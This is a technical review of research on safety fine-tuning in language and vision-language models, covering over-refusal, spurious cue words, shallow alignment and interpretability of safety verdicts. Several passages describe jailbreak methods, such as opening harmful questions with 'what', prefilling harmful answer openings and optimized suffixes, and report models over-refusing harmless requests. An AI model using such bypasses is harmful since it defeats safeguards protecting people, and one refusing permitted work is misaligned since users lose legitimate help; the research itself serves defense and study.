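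Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in text-only language models. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these harmless versions before safety fine-tuning and 71.37% afterwards, even though the training also included harmless examples. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to as low as 45.38%, so the model was evidently reacting to their resemblance to the training requests.

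They then changed only the harmless part of the training data. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the fine-tuned model refused 95.75% of school maths problems, none of which it had refused before fine-tuning. With 248 examples built from the harmless remainders, it refused 0.99%. This is good causal evidence that over-refusal depends on which harmless examples accompany the refusals. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, the change reduced the refusal rate from 99.85% to 59.21%, still well above the 16.83% before fine-tuning. But attack success on SorryBench's harmful requests rose from 1.36% to 7.95%.

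### Swapping the opening word

Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned VLMs rely on a question's opening word by rewording VLGuard's harmful test questions to open with "what" and its harmless ones to open with "share". They tried three rewordings of each harmful question, where one success was enough, but only one rewording of each harmless question. Mixed fine-tuning combines VLGuard with LLaVA's ordinary training data, while post-hoc fine-tuning applies VLGuard after the ordinary training.

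| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | Attack success, original | Attack success, "what", three tries | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, "share", one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |

The 13-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The effect also appeared on other tests. With three tries, "what" raised the mixed model's attack success rate from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from 0% to 20% on FigStep.

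The over-refusal result is more convincing. "Share" has no effect on the original model, and each harmless question gets only one try, so the word's effect must come from fine-tuning. One harmless question that triggered a refusal was "Share the drink type in the image." Chen and colleagues also trained models by unlearning, which doesn't use refusals as targets, and those models reacted much less to the word.

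The attack result is harder to interpret, because the original model also gets worse, from 64.25% to 90.27%. It had no VLGuard training to bypass. Part of the increase simply comes from counting the worst of three answers. With one try, the original model's rate is 74.43% and the mixed model's is 24.66%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the mixed model's one-try figure is 29%.) If three tries at 24.66% were independent, at least one would succeed on

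$$1 - (1 - 0.2466)^3 \approx 57\%$$

of the questions, close to the 54.98% that Chen and colleagues observed. Most of the difference between 25% and 55% is therefore just the effect of repeated chances. The larger number still matters in practice, because a real attacker can keep asking, and the success rate approached 90% with more tries.

Even so, an increase from 0.23% to 24.66% with a single try is large. But the phrase "safety mirage" obscures the fact that the mixed model still refused 70.14% of the harmful questions that opened with "what". If it had learned only the opening word, it would have answered nearly all of them. "Share" may have a stronger effect than "what" because it never opens a harmless training question, so it predicts refusal almost perfectly, whereas "what" is only a strong sign that an answer is wanted.

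### Is it really the word?

Chen and colleagues tested whether rewording in general, rather than the opening word "what", caused the increase. They repeatedly paraphrased the harmful questions without starting them with "what". The fine-tuned model continued to refuse, so neither repeated attempts nor paraphrasing alone explains the increase.

They also replaced single words with a blank placeholder and measured the probability of refusal. Blanking out "what" in a harmful question made refusal much more likely, and blanking out "share" in a harmless question made it less likely. The slight oddness of a sentence with a blank in it would not alone explain both results, because they go in opposite directions.

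Changes to the image made almost no difference. With added noise, blur or altered colours, the mixed model's attack success rate with "what" stayed between 54% and 55%. The cue works through the text. These results don't show that the model ignores the image, because light noise and blur leave its content recognisable.

A bigger worry is that the judge model is told to check only whether an answer is detailed, clear and relevant to the question and image, not whether it is harmful. If a rewording makes a question milder, a relevant but harmless answer still counts as a successful attack. One published rewording, "What can be used to create a promotion?", is harmless unless its image makes it harmful. The original model's results may reflect the same problem. Most of its increase in one-try attack success came from a drop in irrelevant answers, from 30.09% to 21.95%, so the new questions may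 simply be easier to answer. The fall in the mixed model's refusals, from 99.77% to 70.14%, is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge model.

The strongest evidence that the training data is to blame comes from a model trained on SPA-VL instead of VLGuard. Most SPA-VL questions open with "what", including many whose preferred answers are refusals. When Chen and colleagues opened harmless questions with "what", this model's refusal rate rose from about 39% to 79%. The same word makes the VLGuard model answer, so the difference has to come from the training rather than the word's meaning. The data may not be the only cause, though, because the SPA-VL model also used a different training method (PPO).

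To attack the SPA-VL model, Chen and colleagues used "please", a rare opening in its training data. With one try, the success rate rose from about 12% to nearly 30%. They suggest that an unfamiliar opening disrupts the pattern the model learned. This is plausible, but it makes the theory rather flexible, because a word can now be a cue if it is either common in one kind of example or rare everywhere. A better test would use the word counts to predict which words work before trying them.

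### Why nonsense text did less damage

Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that adds a string of nonsense tokens, chosen by an optimisation algorithm, to the end of each harmful question. On the mixed model, it succeeded 5.54% of the time with three tries, compared with 54.98% for the "what" attack. They conclude that the main weakness is the spurious cue rather than a general vulnerability to optimised text.

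One reason for the difference is that the string goes at the end, so the question keeps its original opening and any cue for refusal it contains. Opening the question with "what" removes that cue and adds a cue for answering.

However, the nonsense string was also a weak attack. The researchers computed it on the original model, using a single harmful example, and then reused it for every question and every model. Even on the original model, it raised the success rate only from 64.25% to 72.90% with three tries, a lower rate than "what" achieved with one try. The "what" attack draws on knowledge of the fine-tuned model's training data. An adaptive attack would optimise the string against the fine-tuned model, and the 5.54% figure doesn't measure how well that would work.

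All these experiments used versions of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, safety data from two collections, and cues in the question text. We would need evidence from other models to know whether the problem is more general.

### Newer models and cues in images

A direct replication on a leading commercial model would require counting the words in its safety training data, which developers generally don't publish. Researchers therefore test newer models indirectly, by changing something superficial and seeing whether refusals change, but they can't trace the effect to an imbalance in the data.

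*SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) uses 60 household scenarios, each with one instruction for a robot and two synthetic images. In one scenario, the instruction is to put the items on the counter into a glass jar. This is safe if the items are sweets, but dangerous if they are detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children. The prompt told the model to check for risks before answering. Adding a sticker with the word "DANGER" to the safe images raised over-refusal from 20.0% to 73.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and from 23.3% to 91.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

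A danger label is less clearly spurious than the word "share", since a sensible person would also take it seriously, though they could then look at the sweets and carry on. A "SAFE" sticker had a smaller effect. It roughly halved over-refusal in both models and only slightly reduced refusals in the dangerous scenes.

Coloured circles are a better example of a cue unrelated to harm. On an older set of simulated scenes, Hinojosa and colleagues drew circles around objects and used the prompt to direct the smaller Qwen3-VL to them. The model refused 73.1% of the dangerous instructions and 38.8% of the safe ones when the circles were red, compared with 41.8% and 14.9% when they were white. Much of the effect seems to depend on the word "red" in the prompt as well as the colour in the image. When the prompt mentioned circles without naming a colour, red circles led to refusals in only 46.3% of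 the dangerous scenes.

Closed models reacted differently to circles combined with an instruction to focus on them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's over-refusal rose from 20.9% to 49.3%, while the share of dangerous scenes in which it named the hazard hardly changed (9.0% to 10.4%). Gemini-3 Flash named the hazard in 76.1% of dangerous scenes, up from 47.8%, and its over-refusal fell slightly. The set has 67 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but the increases in Claude's over-refusal and Gemini's hazard naming are large.

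In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 VLMs to describe images that contained written harmful instructions. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time when the background was plain and 82% when it was noisy. Ren and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on noisy attack images, so that noise became a cue for refusal. This would be the same mechanism as in VLGuard, but they could not test their explanation without access to the training data. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the plain images, so a high refusal rate on this task is avoidable.

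A blank image is an even cleaner test because it has no content that could justify a change. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding one to OR-Bench requests clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings. The models became stricter in 10 settings and more permissive in 7. Wherever refusals of both harmful and harmless requests changed clearly, they moved in the same direction. A blank image can therefore make a model refuse more, as "share" did in the VLGuard experiment, or less, as "what" did. LLaVA-1.5's jump in unsafe answers with a blank image is an example of the second effect. It is unclear why a given model moves one way or the other.

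Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can teach something more general than wording. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares matched harmful items that ask the model either to answer a question about an image or to point to something in it. Models refused much less often when asked to point, so their refusals depended on the form of the task as well as on the harm. Fine-tuning on both forms improved safety on both, including in a domain absent from the training data, and over-refusal stayed limited. In the model's internal representations, harmful requests moved towards the refusal direction while harmless ones stayed roughly where they were. These results would be unlikely if the model had learned only the wording of its training questions, unless the new domain shared that wording. The new domain has just 164 items, so the result needs to be replicated.

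Similar shortcuts also appear in multimodal reasoning models and text guard models. According to *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), training multimodal reasoning models on a teacher model's safety answers can substantially increase refusals of borderline requests. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in two training sets for text guard models. Adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response could make the guard judge it harmless.

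### Safety in the first few words of an answer

Researchers also call safety training "shallow" in a sense that concerns the opening of the answer, not the question. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model produces. If the model doesn't refuse in those tokens, little else stops it from answering a harmful request.

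They tested this on text models by taking harmful questions with harmful answers already written out. At each position $k$ in the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the base model it came from:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})} .$$

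Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The result, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

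A few opening words can make a model with no safety training look fairly safe. The Llama 2 base model, for example, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also made a safety-trained model's answers begin with the start of a harmful one, and its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

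Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. Human writers rarely produce examples in which an answer starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful openings, so it gets little training in recovering from them. The base model can also already continue a sentence that begins "I cannot", so training mostly has to teach it to start that way.

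The pattern persists in Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat newer text model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a KL divergence of about 1.8 early in the answer and 0.5 late in it. But safety training doesn't have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training nearly tripled the suppression of harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100. How far such improvements reach is less certain, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models trained with an earlier deepening method refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

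The evidence for VLMs is less direct. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues) found that words of refusal or warning in the answers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL appear mostly at the beginning and end. A typical bad answer gives harmful instructions and then adds that the activity is illegal. The paper calls this "delayed safety awareness", but people also tend to put disclaimers at the end, so the position of the words is weak evidence of what the model recognises midway.

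Their analysis of internal activations is more informative. They used 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar text but different images. The two groups were distinguishable at the first token of the answer but harder to tell apart midway through. This fits the idea that the information needed to refuse is available at the start and then fades, although the evidence is a visual comparison of plots. *ETA* (2024) adds some behavioural evidence. Beginning a VLM's answer with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant," significantly reduced unsafe answers, even though the phrase is not itself a refusal.

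The two kinds of shallowness can occur separately. A model could recognise harm perfectly, but that recognition might affect only the first few words of its answer. Another model could refuse for a bad reason, such as the word "share", and keep refusing no matter how its answer began.

Shallow safety training and reliance on surface wording probably reinforce each other. Llama 2's chat model opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". If nearly all the target refusals in a training set begin the same way, the model mostly learns whether to start a refusal at the first token, and a cue as simple as the question's opening word can determine that choice. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers some support from text models, where formulaic openings in the training answers made models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when those openings contained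 no explicit refusal. If a harmful question opens with a word the model doesn't associate with refusal, the answer could then start without one, and a model with shallow safety training has little to stop it from continuing.

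## Does the model use the picture when it judges safety?

A vision-language model can refuse a harmful request about a photograph without using the photograph. If someone uploads a gambling scene and asks for help with an online gambling site, the words alone are enough to prompt a refusal. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave reason to suspect this, since their refusals depended heavily on the first word of the question. To find out whether a model uses the picture, researchers need test items in which the words alone don't determine whether the request is safe.

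### When the words give the danger away

Many older test items don't meet this condition. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call the problem visual safety information leakage, meaning that the text already states the danger the image was supposed to supply. If $J$ is a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, an unsafe item with text $T$ and image $I$ leaks when

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}.$$

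Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model, labelled the items of four test sets with and without their images. In SafeBench, the question set from the FigStep paper, it labelled 54.80% of the items unsafe with their images, and still labelled 54.40% of all items unsafe from the text alone. In each of the four sets, fewer than 1% of the items were labelled unsafe only when the image was included.

These figures would look the same if the guard model paid little attention to images. Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on safety examples that contained only text. The model then responded safely to 96.40% of SafeBench and 99.64% of VLSafe, another of the four sets. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, which has images, gave 99.20% on SafeBench and 95.95% on VLSafe. A model can evidently do very well on these tests without learning anything about dangerous pictures.

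VLSBench, their own test set, has 2,241 items without the leak, because GPT-4o rewrote the harmful questions so that they no longer mentioned what the image shows. In one item, a picture of drugs and syringes accompanies a question about getting fast results "with this equipment". A response counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes a warning.

| Safe responses on VLSBench | No safety fine-tuning | Text-only fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on VLGuard |
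|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 6.60% | 13.99% | 21.26% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 8.65% | 14.71% | 28.03% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 13.77% | 67.42% | 78.39% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that text-only training is enough for leaky tests, but that training with images works better once the leak is gone. The table supports this, with gains of 7 to 13 points. However, it also shows that text-only training raised Qwen2-VL's score by 54 points on questions with almost no harmful words. This fits their account less well, because the model must have learned more than a reaction to such words.

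The model may simply have become more cautious about everything. Every item in VLSBench is unsafe, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%. In a smaller test on 200 items, Qwen2-VL's score rose from 16.0% to 29.5% when the researchers removed the image. Nearly all of the extra safe responses were refusals, probably because the model had no picture to answer about.

### Harmless parts, dangerous whole

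Another way to prevent leakage is to combine an image and a request that are each harmless alone. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced a test set of this kind, called SIUO. According to the paper, a model needs to integrate the image with the text, know the relevant facts, and reason about what the user intends and what would happen next. SIUO is small, with 167 items in nine areas such as self-harm and privacy, according to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). Like VLSBench, SIUO contains no safe combinations, so a model loses no points for needless caution.

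*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model uses the picture by pairing the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. Asking how to practise running is fine on a clean walkway and dangerous at the edge of a cliff. The test set, MSSBench, has 1,960 combinations of request and image, half of them safe. Some are chat questions and others are household instructions for a robot, such as turning on a microwave that has a knife inside. A model that ignores the scene can't average more than 50%, whether it always answers or always warns.

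| Appropriate responses on MSSBench | Chat, safe scene | Chat, unsafe scene | Household task, safe scene | Household task, unsafe scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 99.1% | 1.7% | 99.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 19.8% | 99.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 34.3% | 98.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 43.5% | 98.4% | 13.4% |

LLaVA-1.6 answered almost every request regardless of the scene. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the picture, since its behaviour differed between safe and dangerous scenes, but it missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

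Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they asked the models directly whether the user's intended action was safe, all of them caught more dangers but also raised more false alarms. Adding a human-written description of the scene helped further, especially for the open models. On the chat questions, the open models improved even with descriptions they had written themselves. They sometimes named the hazard in their own description, yet did not account for it when they judged the same picture without the description. On household tasks, the models' own descriptions made their judgements worse, because the descriptions were full of irrelevant detail.

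The models in the table date from 2024, but *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using real photographs. In one example, a user asks how to get to a street, and the photograph shows that the road is badly flooded. The model has to point out the risk, so a bare refusal counts as a failure. The best of the 18 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pointed out the risk in 57.2% of the unsafe items, and the average was about 31%.

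### Did the model see the hazard?

A model that misses a hazard may have failed to see it, or may have seen it but misjudged the danger. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, a test set built to tell these failures apart.

It has 57 text pairs, in which the image stays the same and one word of the request changes. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes it unsafe. It also has 60 image pairs, in which the request stays the same and only one region of the picture changes, typically under 3% of its area. For example, a traffic light turns red, or a sweet on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. Two people checked that each image and each request was harmless on its own.

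Each image pair also comes with a perception question about the change, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The models answered this question in one run and judged the safety of the combination in another, with a yes or no each time. A model gets a pair right only if it gives the correct verdict on both versions.

| SSU-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs judged correctly, of 57 | 43 | 39 | 28 |
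| Text pairs judged correctly without the image | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Image pairs with both images perceived, of 60 | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Image pairs judged correctly, of 60 | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard perceived | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

These models do use the picture, since their scores on the text pairs fall by roughly half without it. The remaining correct verdicts come from mild leakage in the text, where a word like "beyond" can sound riskier than "behind" even without a picture.

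On the image pairs, the models answered perception questions correctly far more often than they judged safety correctly. The three models called 78 unsafe images safe, and in 61 of those cases they answered the perception question correctly. A habit of answering "yes" doesn't explain this, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also answered the perception question correctly for the safe image in the pair.

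However, the perception question directs the model to the hazard. The 61 cases therefore show that the image vectors contained the information and that the model could use it when prompted, but not that the model had detected the hazard while judging safety. The tracing experiments suggest that it often had not.

### Tracing a verdict through the layers

Each layer of the backbone updates the vector at every position in the input. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions, with weights that determine how much each one contributes. In these experiments, the image comes first, then the request, and the model's verdict comes from the vector at the last position.

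Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used two techniques to follow the verdict along this route. Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Suppose the request is "Can I cross the light now?" and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 when the light is green and 0.2 when it is red. The researchers run the red version but replace the vector at one position, after one layer, with the vector from the green run. They measure the effect as

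$$R = \frac{\tilde P_{\text{unsafe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $P_{\text{safe}}$ and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the two original inputs, and $\tilde P_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the probability for the unsafe input after the copy. If the copy raises 0.2 to 0.76, then $R = 0.56/0.7 = 0.8$, so that position carried most of the difference between the verdicts at that layer.

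Attention knockout stops some positions from attending to others over a few consecutive layers. If the model still separates the safe and unsafe versions, it didn't need that connection in those layers.

The researchers applied these techniques to the pairs that the models had judged correctly, and found that the verdict forms in three stages.

1. In the early layers, the changed word or image region carries the difference. Copying the vectors of the edited region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of randomly chosen image positions.
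2. In the middle layers, the text after the changed part carries it. For image pairs, this text is the request itself and the formatting that follows. The words are identical in both versions, so their vectors can differ only because they have taken in information from the picture. Recovery peaked at 0.59 to 0.94.
3. From a certain layer on, the last position carries it alone. Copying its vector had almost no effect before this "handoff layer" and gave a recovery of 0.91 to 0.96 after it. The handoff came 54 to 70% of the way through the layers, at nearly the same layer for text pairs and image pairs.

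Attention knockout confirmed that the picture affects the verdict mainly through the words of the request. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to any image position, at least 92% of the gap between the verdicts remained. When they instead stopped the request positions from attending to the image positions, only 24 to 56% remained. The model makes little direct use of the picture when it gives its verdict, so a hazard has little effect unless information about it has already reached the words of the request.

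### A direction for "unsafe"

At the handoff layer, a single direction in the activations largely determines the verdict. To find it, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues took the last position's vector for the safe version of each pair, subtracted the vector for the unsafe version, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the last position of a new unsafe input changed the verdict to "safe". Removing the direction around the handoff layer left at most 28% of the gap between the verdicts, while removing random directions left nearly all of it.

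The direction is almost the same whether it is computed from text pairs or image pairs, and each version changed the verdicts on the other kind of pair. The direction even changed verdicts on MSSBench, where the two scenes in each pair are entirely different photographs.

Since the models answered "yes" for safe, the direction might have encoded the word "yes" rather than safety. A control test reversed the instruction, so that "yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction still pushed the verdict towards safe, now expressed as "no", in all 65 pairs tested on Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 on Gemma-3. The test excluded InternVL3 because it couldn't follow the reversed instruction.

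Unlike Zhang and colleagues' safety direction, this one concerns only the judgement, because the models never refuse in these tests.

A linear classifier trained on the last position's vectors predicted the model's own verdict almost perfectly, but it predicted the true label only about as well as the model's output did. This suggests that the last position doesn't hold a more accurate judgement than the one the model outputs, at least not in a form that a linear classifier can find.

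### Where the hazard gets lost

The researchers then examined the 59 failures in which a model had perceived the hazard but judged both images safe. For each one, they measured how far the unsafe image moved the vectors in the direction typical of a correctly judged hazard.

When the models missed a hazard, the vectors in the edited region moved as far as they did for hazards the models caught, but the vectors for the words of the request moved only 9 to 20% as far. When the researchers asked the perception question about the same images, the figure was 75 to 85%. The image vectors therefore contain information about the hazard, but little of that information reaches the words when the question is about safety. The words also attended less to the edited region than they did in correctly judged pairs, although this difference was not statistically significant for Gemma-3.

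In these failures, the model doesn't pick out the part of the picture that matters for the request. The representation shift between text and image inputs can't explain the failures by itself, because both versions of a pair contain an image of the same size.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried to supply the missing step while the model runs. They calculated how strongly each image position would push the words of the request towards "unsafe" if those words attended only to that position. Then, in the layers up to about the handoff, they multiplied by 32 the attention weights from the request to the top 10% of positions. The method doesn't require the hazard's location as input, but it does require access to the model's internals and a set of correctly judged pairs.

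The boost recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. It also caused 15 false alarms among 142 safe images that the models had previously judged safe. Lowering the threshold for calling something unsafe recovered 18 hazards and caused 12 false alarms, so extra caution alone doesn't explain the gain. Applying the same boost in later layers recovered only one hazard, as one would expect if the models have already formed their verdict by then.

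The method also improved all three models on MSSBench without retuning. InternVL3 gained the most, going from 72 to 187 correct pairs out of 600, but it still got more than two thirds of them wrong.

The main findings also hold in two newer open models. Gemma 4 perceived 25 of the 32 unsafe images it judged safe, and Meta's Muse Glimmer perceived 22 of 24. The three stages appeared in both models.

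### From a verdict to a real answer

In almost all of these experiments, the models acted as safety classifiers, instructed to answer only yes or no and not to carry out the request. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to answer the user's question, such as whether to wear a particular helmet, and nothing in the prompt reminds it to consider safety. A model that judges safety correctly in the test may still fail to warn the user.

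Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues partly filled this gap with a further experiment. They let the models answer the requests normally while pushing their activations towards "unsafe" along the direction computed from text pairs. The share of answers with a warning rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, while random pushes had little effect. In one example, the request was to use a photo as the cover image for a camera listing. Qwen2.5-VL's original answer described the photo as "an excellent choice", but its answer after the push mentioned that the photo included an identity card.

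The verdict direction evidently affects ordinary answers too. It is less clear whether it improves them, because the figures combine safe and unsafe images. Gemma-3's 82% means that about 98 of 120 answers contained warnings. Only 60 of the 120 answers were about unsafe images, so at least 38 of the warnings were about safe ones.

Current commercial models also fail in ordinary answers. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models with pictures that implied a harmful aim the question didn't mention. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help in 45.6% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Luna in 54.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 66.7%. None of the three is its developer's strongest model, and the tests include no harmless counterparts, so the figures don't measure over-refusal.

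### Declining to answer despite the evidence

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by declining to answer even though the picture contains what it needs. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied this with harmless questions about ordinary pictures, such as whether there is a fork in the image. They asked each question once normally and once with an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible.

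| Share of questions declined under the cautious instruction | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | 28% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 44% | 40% | 36% |

The columns are three standard sets of questions about images. The paper's table shows these figures as 0.32, 0.28 and so on under a percent sign, but they are fractions, because elsewhere in the paper the same 0.32 adds up to 1 with the shares of correct and incorrect answers. Without the cautious instruction, Phi-3-Vision declined 4 to 7% of the questions and the other models declined none.

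To test whether the picture still mattered when a model abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured how the score of the first word of the response changed. At layer $l$, the influence of the picture is

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}},$$

where $z_l$ is the score of that word. The influence remained when the models abstained, although in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 it weakened in the deeper layers. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models still "see" the answer. But when a model abstains, the word in question is the start of the abstention, such as "Not" in "Not visible". The measurement shows that the picture affects the decision to abstain, which is weaker than showing that the model has the answer.

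A better test was to subtract the direction that separates abstentions from answers and see how the model then responded. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose by 18 points and incorrect ones by 5, so the model could usually have answered correctly when it had abstained. On POPE, where the questions ask whether an object is present, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30. Many of those abstentions may have been sensible. Others may actually have been answers, since the keyword rule counts "Not visible" as an abstention even when the question is whether there is a car in the picture.

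These results show that how readily a model answers can change a great deal while the picture, the question and the weights stay the same. They cover only harmless questions, asked under an instruction that explicitly invites caution, so they aren't evidence about how models refuse harmful requests.

### Perception, judgement and refusal can fail separately

A model can see a hazard and misjudge it, or judge it correctly and still give the wrong response. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) measured how often these failures occur in ordinary answers. They gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,181 combinations of image and request. Each model answered the request normally and, in a separate run, reported what in the text and image mattered for safety. GPT-5.4 compared both outputs with reference answers.

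The model's behaviour and its report of the evidence were both right in only 9.8% of cases. In 29.8%, the model behaved correctly but its report missed something important about the evidence. In another 16.2%, the report was mostly right but the behaviour was wrong. The models scored about 71 out of 100 for identifying the relevant text and part of the image, but only 44 for explaining how the two combine to create a risk. This agrees with SSU-Bench, where models missed the hazard when they had to connect the picture with the words.

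These reports are weaker evidence than the tracing experiments, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. Some models may also be bad at the report format. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, chose the right level of caution less often in the report than in its ordinary answers.

Li and Liu therefore also edited the dangerous part out of the text or picture. Claude Opus 4.6 treated 77.9% of the dangerous originals as unsafe, and in 74.9% of those cases it stopped doing so after the edit. In the rest it still treated the edited version as unsafe, much as the VLGuard-trained models refused harmless questions that began with "share". ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision treated only 37.0% of the dangerous originals as unsafe, but it stopped doing so after the edit in 96.4% of those cases. A robust safety feature would have to respond both to the danger and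 to its removal, and a refusal rate on harmful requests measures only the first.

Making a model more cautious helps only if the model is too permissive. On SSU-Bench, InternVL3 mostly missed hazards, and a stricter threshold raised its score for correctly judged pairs from 15 to 24. Gemma-3 more often raised false alarms, and the same change lowered its score from 23 to 22. Directing the models' attention to the relevant parts of the picture raised the scores to 30 for InternVL3 and 29 for Gemma-3. Training on visual safety reasoning is meant to build a similar connection between picture and request into the model's weights.

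## Can training be changed so that safety holds?

In VLGuard's training data, the answer to a harmful request is usually a short apology. A model can learn to produce that apology without working out why a picture and a request are dangerous together. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B, an open VLM, on VLGuard and tested it on MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe scene and a dangerous one. The share of appropriate responses rose from 3.00% to 60.33% in dangerous scenes but fell from 99.67% to 63.33% in safe ones.

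The model had mostly become more likely to refuse any request. It refused 42.50% of the harmless requests when they came with the safe photograph, and 48.65% when the photograph was replaced with a plain white image, which contains no hazard to recognise.

### Training on reasons instead of apologies

Ding and colleagues' first fix kept VLGuard's images and questions but replaced the answers. For each of the 2,000 unsafe inputs, a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote a short explanation of why the input was unsafe, followed by a safe response. The training objective is still ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but much more of the training signal depends on the image, because a model can predict a stock apology without using the image but needs it to predict an explanation of what the image shows.

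Their second repair also changed the inputs. They built MIS, a data set with about 4,000 training examples that each combine a written request with two images. A language model drafted harmful requests about two objects, then replaced the objects' names with references to the images. An image generator drew the objects. The larger InternVL model then wrote safe answers that describe the images and reason about what they imply together. In one test item, a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately but together suggest secret filming. The researchers added 500 ordinary examples to preserve general ability.

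| InternVL2.5-8B on MSSBench | Safe scenes correct | Dangerous scenes correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 99.67% | 3.00% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard, short apologies | 63.33% | 60.33% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard, written reasons | 88.33% | 35.44% | 61.9% |
| Two-image data, written reasons | 87.67% | 40.00% | 63.8% |

Written reasons barely improved the average score for VLGuard, where a model that ignores the scene can get at most 50%. They removed many false alarms, but the model also missed more dangers. In Qwen2-VL, the average fell from 63.2% to 57.1%. The two-image data gave the best average for InternVL, but by only two points.

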